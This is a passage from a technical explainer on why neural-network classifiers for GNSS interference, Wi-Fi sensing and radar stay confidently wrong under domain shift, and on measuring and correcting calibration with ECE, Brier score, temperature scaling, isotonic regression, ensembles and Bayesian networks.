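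The team compared 17 neural network designs before testing across areas. These are the accuracies when they left out the weakest interference:

| Receiver | Training area | Accuracy in Area 1 | Accuracy in Area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single antenna | Area 1 | 99.6% | 21.9% |
| Single antenna | Area 2 | 15.7% | 98.1% |
| Single antenna | Both | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Four-element array | Area 1 | 99.4% | 4.6% |
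| Four-element array | Area 2 | 4.3% | 99.3% |
| Four-element array | Both | 99.4% | 99.0% |

Including the weakest interference raised accuracy in the transfer from Area 1 to Area 2, but only to 37.2% for the single antenna and 17.0% for the array, which is still very poor. A version of the network that also estimated the interference's properties failed in the same way. With the single antenna, its average bandwidth error grew from 0.2 MHz in Area 1 to 13.5 MHz in Area 2, and its error in signal strength from 0.5 to 8.7 dB.

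Heublein and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the types of interference, the surroundings and the receiver conditions. The types of interference matter a great deal because Area 2 included chirps and triangular sweeps that were missing or rare in Area 1, so a network trained in Area 1 assigned them to familiar classes. With the array, it labelled 306 of 325 triangular sweeps as spoofing.

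The drop therefore reflects both unknown classes and domain shift, and the overall accuracies don't show how much each contributed. Scoring only the types present in both areas would give a better estimate of domain shift. Leakage may also have raised the scores under matched conditions, because the study reports an 80/20 split between training and test data but not whether each transmission stayed entirely on one side.

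Training on both areas restored accuracy, but it doesn't show how the network would perform in a third area. A second experiment comes closer to answering that, because it trained networks on data from elsewhere and tested them on Jammertest data. With the single-antenna receiver, training on indoor recordings gave 53.8%, 83.2% or 57.4%, depending on the amplifier configuration. Training on recordings from an open field gave 79.1%, and training on simulated signals gave 37.8%. In this comparison, changing the amplifier configuration made a larger difference than replacing the best indoor recordings with the outdoor ones.

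The study didn't test whether the classifier could reject an unfamiliar type of interference or whether its confidence matched its accuracy. It therefore doesn't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught the triangular sweeps.

### An indoor hall and two highways

Controlled recordings can separate causes that Jammertest mixes together. In *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*, Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2025) placed a signal generator and an antenna at opposite ends of a 1,320-square-metre hall. They recorded six types of interference and an interference-free class, then changed the signal paths by putting up absorber walls in ten arrangements.

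Accuracy was 99.9% when training and test data shared the same interference settings and fell only to 96.2% when properties such as bandwidth differed. It also stayed above 96% for most combinations of training and test wall arrangements. But the worst combination, which paired the open hall with an arrangement of five walls near the generator, scored 34.1%. Swapping the training and test data for that pair raised accuracy to 97.3%.

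The researchers blame the worst results on walls that absorbed the signal completely. That is plausible, but the arrangements also contained different selections of interference types, so the controlled comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the walls. The swap shows that a single cross-domain figure can mislead, because the same two sets of recordings can make a classifier look either robust or nearly useless.

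In their highway study, which used a receiver on a bridge, Heublein and colleagues also report 99.9% accuracy under matched conditions. That figure is of very little use because only 253 of the 197,827 snapshots from the first highway contained interference, so a program that always answered "no interference" would also be right 99.9% of the time. The F2-score, which gives extra weight to missed detections, is a more useful measure. The best network scored 0.95 out of 1.

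The same study found that training on indoor data was ineffective for the highways, but the hall study reports, without figures, that a network trained indoors worked well outdoors where there were few reflections. Different equipment may explain the disagreement, since the highway receiver's snapshots were 2,000 times as long as those in the hall. Even two antennas side by side in the hall produced different patterns from the same chirp.

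The studies also differ in what they tested besides accuracy:

| Recordings | Accuracy in matched conditions | Accuracy in changed conditions | Test of confidence | Test of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammertest | 97.1% to 99.6% | 3.6% to 37.2% between areas | None | None |
| Indoor hall | 99.9% | 34.1% for the worst pair of wall arrangements | Uncertainty reported, but no calibration test | None |
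| Highways and indoor sites | 99.9% on highways | Indoor training ineffective on highways | Confidence used to choose training labels | Outlier detectors tested only for finding interference |

The hall study used ten separately trained networks to estimate uncertainty, which was higher for types of interference that looked alike. The study didn't test whether the estimate could warn of errors after the walls were moved.

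The highway study used confidence to label new training data automatically. Four networks voted on the label of each unlabelled indoor snapshot, and a vote counted only if its softmax confidence passed a threshold. When all four agreed, up to 99.98% of the labels were right. The networks had trained on labelled snapshots from the same indoor recordings, so this result is encouraging only for familiar conditions. The study's 29 outlier detectors had to detect that interference was present, but they didn't have to identify a jammer as a new type, as open-set rejection requires. Even so, their accuracy was only about 50% to 70% on recordings from the Austrian Alps, where reflections complicated the signal.

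### Which interference is easy to notice

Packet loss is the easiest warning sign to measure. A Wi-Fi sensing system can count the measurements in each window and withhold the label when there are too few. It has to count them before interpolation fills the gaps. The check works whether there is too little data because a neighbouring network is busy or because the user's own network is idle.

A raised noise floor can be another warning sign. In the apartment tests by Wei and colleagues, SNR was fairly steady without interference, with slightly larger fluctuations during walking. With interference, it fluctuated strongly during all four activities. A system could treat a window with such strong fluctuations as unreliable, although it could no longer use SNR to distinguish walking from sitting.

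Packet loss is a poor indicator of whether the remaining CSI measurements are clean. A burst of interference that starts after the training symbols can destroy a packet's data while leaving its CSI intact, and a weaker burst during those symbols can distort the CSI of a packet that arrives without errors.

Interference can make simple indicators from a satellite receiver misleading. During indoor interference tests in the highway study, the number of visible Galileo satellites fell, but the numbers of GPS and GLONASS satellites rose. An alarm based on the GPS count alone would have missed the interference. In the road tests, a smartphone in a car with an active jammer kept reporting the same position while the car moved. The reported position was a valid location, and anyone following it remotely would have seen what looked like a parked car.

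## Why a wrong prediction can carry high confidence

A classifier's confidence measures how far the highest class score lies above the others, not how well the signal fits the reported class. A signal that fits poorly can still produce a large gap.

### What softmax discards

Suppose the living-room classifier had only three classes: walking, sitting and an empty room. Three possible sets of scores give these results:

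| Walking | Sitting | Empty room | Confidence in "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −8 | −10 | −10 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The first two rows have the same gaps between scores, so they give the same confidence. The low scores in the second row may mean the input gave little support for any class, as might happen when the dog crosses the carpet, but the confidence doesn't reflect this. The energy score, which some systems use to reject unfamiliar inputs, keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards.

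Low scores alone aren't a reliable warning, because the usual training loss doesn't constrain their overall level. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves those probabilities unchanged.

In the third row, confidence rises from 0.79 to 0.96 with no new evidence about the class. Doubling every weight and offset in the network's last layer would double the scores for every input. The classifier would choose the same class for each input as before, so it would make the same mistakes with higher confidence.

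### Why training favours large scores

Classification networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one training example is:

loss = −ln p(true class)

If the man is walking, scores of (2, 0, 0) give a loss of 0.24, (4, 0, 0) give 0.04 and (8, 0, 0) give 0.0007. The loss never reaches zero, so raising the score for walking always reduces it further.

Mistakes on the training data push confidence down. If the man is actually sitting, changing the logits from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises the loss from 2.2 to 4.0. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 training windows correctly, has the same confidence in each label, and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two classes. Its average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.80. If it labels all 100 correctly, the loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 1.

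Sensing networks can easily reach that point when their training windows overlap and are nearly identical. Many designers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this reduces overconfidence.

High confidence scores do little harm while the classifier is nearly always right. But moving a sofa can lower its accuracy without changing its weights, so its scores can stay high.

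### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that many common networks assign almost full confidence to some class when an input is extreme enough. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each.

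Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, where:

scores = α·Vx + a

V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a fixed list of offsets. The differences between scores grow in proportion to α. If Vx is (0.5, 0.3, 0) and the offsets are zero, the highest confidence is 41% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 98% at α = 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction, only delays this rise.

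The theorem holds for almost every direction of x, provided no region's table has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. The theorem doesn't establish which class the network will predict or how large α must be.

For sensing, the theorem's more important condition is that the input can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Receivers also have a limited range, and software that scales every signal to the same power removes the scaling factor α. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how confident a Wi-Fi classifier will be after someone moves a sofa. It does show that ReLU networks don't inherently become less confident as an input moves away from the training data.

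Some classifiers become less confident on inputs far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the scores, and its contribution shrinks as the input gets farther from it. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

### Different signals with the same features

An input can produce high confidence without being extreme. A network compresses its input into a much smaller set of internal numbers, called features, and different inputs can give the same features. If a feature is the average of two measurements, the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both give 2, so later layers can't use that feature to distinguish them.

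The activity classifier by Cotti and colleagues reduces each window to sixteen numbers. If a dog's trot and a man's walk produced the same sixteen numbers, the classifier would label both "walking" with the same confidence. A rejection score based on those numbers would miss the difference too. Even activities it was trained on overlap in two-dimensional maps of each antenna's features, where running lay largely inside the area for walking.

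In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), Tuononen, Vu and colleagues looked for such overlap in a network that recovers transmitted bits from radio signals. They grouped training signals by an internal layer's activity, which depended mainly on SNR and much less on how widely the echoes were spread in time. They then tested signals from an unfamiliar channel with widely spread echoes. When they described the layer by its average activity, 15.6% of these signals fell inside the training groups.

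With a more detailed description of the same layer, only two unfamiliar signals still fell inside the groups, but the share of familiar test signals that fell outside rose from 8% to 21%. The layer therefore still contained most of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar signals, but averaging hid it. Many classifiers, including standard ResNets, average their features just before the last layer, so they may lose this difference too.

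### What scaling to unit power removes

Preprocessing can remove useful information before the signal reaches the network. Suppose a strong link delivers 100 units of signal power and a weak one delivers 1 unit, each with 1 unit of noise. The total powers are 101 and 2, so the weak link is easy to recognise. If software scales both signals to a total power of 1, total power no longer distinguishes them.

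The scaled signals still differ, because noise makes up 1% of one and 50% of the other. In PhyCal, Zhang and colleagues scale every radio frame to the same power but estimate its quality from the waveform, without using the classifier. One clue to quality is that successive samples are correlated in a clean modulated signal but not in white noise. A classifier can in principle learn such clues too, but training it only on strong signals does not teach it to lower its confidence when noise increases.

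Scaling the inputs is useful in Wi-Fi sensing. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) describes standardising the amplitudes on each subcarrier to reduce power differences between devices, and packet scaling improved FuseFi's accuracy. A system could scale its inputs and also store the original power as a separate number to help it recognise weak links.

### Confident errors on CSI-Bench

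CSI-Agent reports error rates of 49.6% to 69.2% for predictions with confidence above 0.9, based on a preliminary experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet to recognise activities from the CSI amplitudes of 21,473 CSI-Bench samples. They then applied it to two types of device, an Echo Spot smart display and an Amazon smart plug, and to two combinations of person and home, all absent from the training data.

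If the model had been well calibrated, fewer than 10% of those confident predictions would have been wrong. Its macro-F1, the average F1 score with each activity weighted equally, also fell from 0.981 under familiar conditions to 0.254 on the new devices and 0.258 on the new combinations.

This is strong evidence that a 0.9 threshold doesn't make predictions safe under these changes. But it doesn't show how many confident mistakes a user would receive, because Zhao and colleagues don't report what share of predictions passed the threshold. If 60% of the passing predictions were wrong, 1,000 windows would produce 540 confident mistakes if 900 predictions passed, but 30 if 50 passed.

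The result also comes from one network design on one dataset, and that network performed poorly on new devices. The Transformer that Zhu and colleagues tested was 61.8% accurate on new devices, though accuracy isn't directly comparable with macro-F1 because frequent activities count for more in accuracy. A classifier that performs better on new devices may also make fewer confident mistakes.

### When confidence does fall

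Confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets with changes such as noise, blur and different artistic styles. The easier the new data was to distinguish from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant. For an ordinary classifier, that constant is the set of class frequencies in the training data, so a network trained equally on twelve activities would approach 8.3% for each.

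Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the features. Training tunes each layer's weights to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its features shrink from layer to layer. The network's fixed offsets then largely determine its output, and they tend to reproduce the class frequencies.

Confidence changes with feature size. If a familiar walk gives scores of (4, 0, 0) and the offsets are zero, confidence is 0.96. Shrinking the features to a quarter of their size gives (1, 0, 0) and a confidence of 0.58. Enlarging the original features by half gives (6, 0, 0) and a confidence of 0.995.

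Kang and colleagues also found that the features grew in some cases, such as when they deliberately altered digit images to mislead the network. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs shrank the features, but adding isolated bright and dark pixels enlarged them and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suggest that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

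Confidence seems to depend on whether the new input resembles something the network has learned to use as evidence. It tends to fall if the input activates few of the learned patterns, and can stay high if the input activates them strongly for the wrong reason. This fits the theorem by Hein and colleagues, which is about strengthening a fixed pattern, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern itself. A Wi-Fi classifier that relies on large fluctuations to recognise walking might therefore be very confident about a dog. Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet predict when confidence will fall or by how much.

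In Wi-Fi sensing, a change in conditions can leave a classifier either unusually uncertain or unusually confident. In one 2022 experiment, the classifier spread its probability over several people after conditions changed. Cotti and colleagues designed their shift score to detect both unusually high uncertainty and unusually high confidence. It compares each window with training windows that received the same activity label, so a very confident "lying down" can raise an alarm if the classifier was normally less sure of that label. The score's performance varied greatly with the receiver's position, so even one kind of physical change didn't affect uncertainty consistently.

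A fall in confidence may also be too small to reveal the errors. If a change in the room lowers average confidence from 0.99 to 0.92 and accuracy from 98% to 40%, many wrong labels will still pass a threshold of 0.9. Even when confidence falls a long way, an ordinary classifier outputs a class.

Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a network to predict rewards: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for giving no label. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns an average of −3.5, so a network that falls back on predicting average rewards gives no label. In their tests, the network withheld labels more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The method depends on this fallback, so it offers no protection when an unfamiliar signal strongly activates the wrong features.

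### Why average confidence is not accuracy

Without true labels, the daughter might estimate the system's accuracy by averaging its confidence over all predictions, the basic method given in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). If the classifier is well calibrated, this average matches its accuracy over a large number of predictions. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that networks calibrated on their original data are rarely calibrated in a new domain.

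Motion detection in four homes shows how badly average uncertainty can rank them. Kachroo and Chinnapalli (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty with Probabilistic Machine Learning Modeling in Wireless Sensing*, trained a small network on Wi-Fi data from three homes and tested it in the fourth, using each home in turn for the test. The network had random weights and outputs so that it could express uncertainty. They measured this as entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly divided:

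| Test home | Accuracy | Mean entropy, no motion | Mean entropy, motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 82.0% | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The network was much less accurate in home 3 than in home 2 but also less uncertain. A two-class prediction at 90% confidence has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the entropy in home 3 would be appropriate for a far more accurate classifier. Kachroo and Chinnapalli describe home 3 as the most uncertain, which is inconsistent with their averages. Results from four homes and one small network can't show how often uncertainty falls along with accuracy.

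Better calibration wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. Suppose a simple classifier predicts "walking" when the signal fluctuates strongly and "sitting" when it doesn't. Half the training windows are walking and half are sitting, and strong fluctuations occur in 90% of the walking windows and 30% of the sitting windows. The classifier is then 80% accurate. Its calibrated confidence is 0.75 for "walking" and 0.875 for "sitting", which averages 0.80 over all windows, the same as its accuracy.

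Later, strong fluctuations become less common, falling from 60% of windows to 36%. Average confidence rises to 0.83, but there are at least two possible explanations:

| What changed | Share of time walking | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He walks less but moves as before | 10% | 0.83 | 72% |
| He moves more gently, and each kind of signal is as likely to mean walking as before | 35% | 0.83 | 83% |

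The classifier produces the same mix of labels and confidences in both cases. Average confidence matches accuracy in the second case, but in the first it rises while accuracy falls. If moving the sofa also changed which signals the activities produce, accuracy could be almost anything.

Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled data can identify its accuracy only if something else determines how labels relate to inputs in the new domain. An engineer could assume that each activity still produces the same signals, as in the first row, or that each signal still has the same meaning, as in the second. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the extra data gives a more precise picture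 of the inputs but can't show which labels belong to them.

A model's error rate on new data can still be estimated without labels for that data when the change suits the method. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that, on the original data, the share of predictions below it equals the error rate. The share below that threshold on new data is then the estimated error rate. Across many image and language tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But it counts every prediction above the threshold as correct, so it would underestimate errors if many wrong predictions had very high confidence, as may have happened on CSI-Bench.

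*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) says existing methods are weak because they rely on the model under test, so it adds a separate, broadly trained model. That could help if the two models make different mistakes. A more direct check is to record what the man is doing in a random sample of moments. With 100 independent moments, the measured accuracy would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, whatever confidence the classifier reported.

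## Measuring and correcting confidence

If someone records what the man in the living room is actually doing, an engineer can compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy. This takes more labelled windows than measuring overall accuracy, because the engineer has to estimate accuracy separately at each level of confidence.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram groups predictions by confidence, often into 10 or 15 bins, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

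The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (2020) credits the measure to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues.

Suppose an engineer tests a classifier on 1,000 windows in the training room and 1,000 in a new room, and its confidences are the same in both:

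| Confidence | Windows per room | Accuracy, training room | Accuracy, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

In the training room, both gaps are 0.02, so the ECE is 0.02. In the new room, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.47. Without the true labels, the engineer would see no difference between the rooms.

### How bins and averages can mislead

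The choice of bins can hide a calibration error or create a false one. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.95 to 600 windows and 0.70 to another 400, and is right 85% of the time in each group. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.12. With one bin covering both groups, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero.

Very small bins can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has confidence 0.90 in every prediction and each prediction gets its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 for right predictions and 0.90 for wrong ones. Since 90% of the predictions are right, the ECE is 0.18 instead of 0.

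When every bin is overconfident, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, regardless of the number of bins. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy.

Averaging over rooms can also hide a failure. If 90% of the test windows came from the training room in the example and 10% from the new room, the pooled ECE would be about 0.07, although it is 0.47 in the new room. Errors in opposite directions can cancel completely. If confidence is 0.80 everywhere, but accuracy is 100% in one home and 60% in another with the same number of windows, the pooled ECE is zero, although the ECE in each home is 0.20.

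### Brier score and log loss

ECE uses only the probability of the chosen class. The Brier score and log loss take into account the probability of the true class, and neither needs bins.

For each prediction, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the class probabilities and the true label, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Log loss is −ln p(true class), the cross-entropy that networks minimise in training, measured here on test data. Both scores are averaged over all predictions, and lower is better.

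If a classifier gives 0.7 to walking, 0.2 to sitting and 0.1 to an empty room, the scores are:

| True class | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Sitting | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Empty room | 1.34 | 2.30 |

The Brier score can't exceed 2, while log loss has no upper limit. A probability of 0.001 for the true class gives a log loss of 6.9, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average.

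Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. If the man is walking in 70% of the windows that look like this one, a probability of 0.7 for walking will score better on average than 0.6 or 0.9. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that, given unlimited data, training on such a loss would therefore produce a perfectly calibrated model.

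Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. They linked this to the networks' size and to details of their design and training. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that, in newer image models, the trend for larger networks to be worse calibrated was negligible under familiar conditions and reversed under domain shift.

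### Correcting a trained classifier

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, divides all the class scores by one number T before softmax:

probabilities = softmax(scores / T)

Scores of (4, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.96 at temperature T = 1, 0.79 at T = 2 and 0.38 at T = 20. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a very high temperature makes all the classes equally likely, and a temperature near zero pushes confidence towards 1. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

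An engineer chooses T by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. Lehmann and colleagues used a calibration set of 400 images. Guo and colleagues described temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest of the methods they tested, and often the most effective.

A single temperature can't raise low confidences while lowering high ones. Isotonic regression can, because it fits a rising curve from the original confidence to the corrected one. Suppose five calibration windows have these results:

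| Original confidence | Result | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Right | 1 |
| 0.9 | Right | 1 |

The procedure assigns 1 to each correct prediction and 0 to each wrong one. Wherever these values fall as confidence rises, it replaces the neighbouring values with their average. Here it averages the values at confidences 0.6 and 0.7.

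The example also shows why isotonic regression needs more data, because a corrected confidence of 1 based on two windows is unreliable. When a classifier has several classes, each class usually gets its own curve, which can change the chosen label. Platt scaling is less flexible and fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers for each class.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points, so disagreement lowers confidence. If three networks give "walking" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30, the average is 0.74. But averaging doesn't help if all three rely on the same misleading pattern.

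An ensemble of separate networks requires training and running every one. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this computation by attaching five small classifiers to one shared network. The classifiers all receive the same features, which limits how much they can disagree.

A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the weights before training, and updates it using Bayes' rule:

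p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) · p(weights)

Computing the exact result takes too much computation for a large network, so designers approximate it. In their Wi-Fi motion detector, Kachroo and Chinnapalli gave each weight a bell curve. Training adjusts the mean and spread of each curve to fit the labels, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. To make a prediction, the system draws weights from the curves.

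According to *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (2023), Bayesian learning guarantees calibration only if the assumed model is right and the designer has enough computing power to avoid crude approximations. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds that a company can't use Bayesian learning when it has only a finished model.

| Method | What it fits | Data | Main cost |
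|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Labelled calibration set | Very little computation |
| Isotonic regression | A rising curve per class | Larger labelled calibration set | Can overfit and change labels |
| Ensemble | Several networks | Original training set | Training and running each network |
| Bayesian network | A distribution over weights | Original training set and a prior | Harder training, usually several runs per prediction |

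Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, report that an ensemble had better accuracy and uncertainty scores than a Bayesian network, with less computation. But the unfamiliar signals in their test were ordinary signals with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them, so the test doesn't show how well either method would work on a new radio channel.

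### Why a correction can fail in a new room

All of these methods learn how confidence relates to accuracy in the data available to the engineer. In the two-room example, assume that there are three classes and that the two losing classes have equal scores. The best temperatures are then very different:

| Temperature | Corrected confidences | ECE, training room | ECE, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
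| 1 (no correction) | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 1.1 (suits the training room) | 0.93 and 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 13 (suits the new room) | 0.40 and 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

An engineer with data only from the training room would choose 1.1 and have no reason to consider 13.

Early research on images had already found this problem. In a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training data, whichever method they used. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) describes that comparison as the first comprehensive test of networks designed to express uncertainty. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a digit classifier on two image collections and tested it on a third, where the ECE was about ten times as high.

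In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) drove a car with a radar on its front bumper through two scenes containing seven kinds of object, including bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. The second scene had a different layout, different driving patterns and some new examples, such as another model of car. Ten networks trained on the first scene averaged 82% accuracy on a separate drive there and 59% in the second scene.

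The researchers fitted every correction on data from the first scene:

| Correction | ECE, first scene | ECE, second scene | Average confidence in wrong labels, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 0.74 |
| I-Max, which sorts scores into bins | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process, which fits a flexible curve | 0.019 | 0.134 | 0.62 |

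All three corrections helped in the second scene, and the Gaussian process more than halved the ECE. But its ECE there was still seven times as large as in the first scene, and I-Max's was 14 times as large. Testing these two methods only in the first scene would have greatly overestimated how well calibrated they were in the second.

Temperature scaling did not help in 2026 tests by Lehmann and colleagues. They froze 16 pretrained image networks, trained a final layer for each on four sets of satellite or aerial images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. At a medium level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. They set the temperature using clear images. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE was 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it.

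Ensembles helped somewhat at this level of cloud but left large errors. For one network, an ensemble made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Ensembles may be able to do better than this, because the members here were only five different final layers on the same fixed network. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

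Lehmann and colleagues also ranked the 16 networks by ECE. The ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud, so a buyer couldn't have used the clear-image ranking to choose a network for cloudy conditions.

Results from wearable sensors are harder to interpret because calibration error did not always rise when accuracy fell. Al Haddad, Wang and Mielle (2025), in *UAC*, tested motion-sensor classifiers on people absent from the training data. On WISDM, a smartwatch dataset with 51 people and 18 activities, the temperature-scaled classifier's accuracy fell from 78% on familiar people to 64% on new ones, and its ECE rose from 0.127 to 0.157. On another smartwatch dataset, SAMoSA, accuracy fell from 75% to 47%, but the ECE improved from 0.216 to 0.138.

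A probable reason is that the classifiers started out underconfident. The system combines predictions from several windows and gives less weight to uncertain ones, but the published formula doesn't divide by the total weight. The final probabilities therefore add up to less than 1 unless every window is completely certain. When accuracy falls, it moves closer to these artificially low confidences. The study's own method, UAC, had the same pattern on SAMoSA. On new people, its accuracy dropped from 97% to 51% while its ECE improved from 0.113 to 0.063, so anyone monitoring only the ECE would have concluded that the classifier worked better on them.

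The Bayesian method in this comparison, which made only the last layer random, was also badly underconfident. On a third dataset, it classified 74% of the new people's gestures correctly but had an ECE of 0.585. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.26 of that, because confidence can't exceed 1. The study lists identical results for the Bayesian method on two datasets under familiar conditions, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

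Other studies of wearable and mobile sensing found that how well a confidence method works depends on what has changed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off to approximate a Bayesian neural network with less computation. Of the methods tested, it worked best for new people but struggled with new activities and new datasets. In a preliminary experiment for *DAPPER* (2021), a method of estimating accuracy without labels in mobile sensing, confidence tracked accuracy best, on average, without temperature correction.

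Evidence from Wi-Fi is less direct. Kachroo and Chinnapalli reported entropy, not ECE. On a reliability diagram, the predictions with confidence above 0.9 in the CSI-Agent experiment would lie at least 0.40 to 0.59 below the diagonal. The ECE across all predictions could be much smaller than this gap or slightly larger, depending on how many predictions had confidence above 0.9.

An engineer could fit a new correction using labels from the new room. If accuracy there is 40%, about 100 independent windows are enough to show that a confidence of 0.95 is badly wrong. But small calibration sets make the result less dependable, according to *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026). The labels may be more useful for retraining, which restored most of FuseFi's lost accuracy on new people.

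### From simulated to real images

A correction made on simulated data can work very well on real data or do serious damage, as Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They studied two models for a search-and-rescue robot with an ordinary colour camera, using 1,240 images. Some were computer renderings of a disaster arena, and the rest were photographs of the same arena after it was built.

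One model, BCPNN, is a brain-inspired network that classifies small square patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a version of the image-recognition network YOLO, labels individual pixels and leaves a pixel blank if its confidence is too low. The researchers fitted the corrections on 104 simulated images and tested them on 72 photographs. The ECE on the photographs was as follows, with 95% intervals where the study gives them:

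| Correction from simulated images | BCPNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 (0.394 to 0.412) | 0.035 (0.007 to 0.058) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.067 (0.062 to 0.076) | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.073 (0.065 to 0.081) | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.071 (0.064 to 0.080) | 0.248 |

Isotonic regression cut BCPNN's ECE by 82%, and temperature scaling worked just as well. Both methods raised YOLO's ECE, isotonic regression sevenfold and temperature scaling 18-fold.

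The change in each model's accuracy between simulated and real patches matters more. BCPNN was 60% accurate on simulated patches and 58% accurate on patches from real photographs, and its average confidence was about 0.98 or 0.99 on both. A correction that lowered its confidence on simulated patches therefore also worked on real ones.

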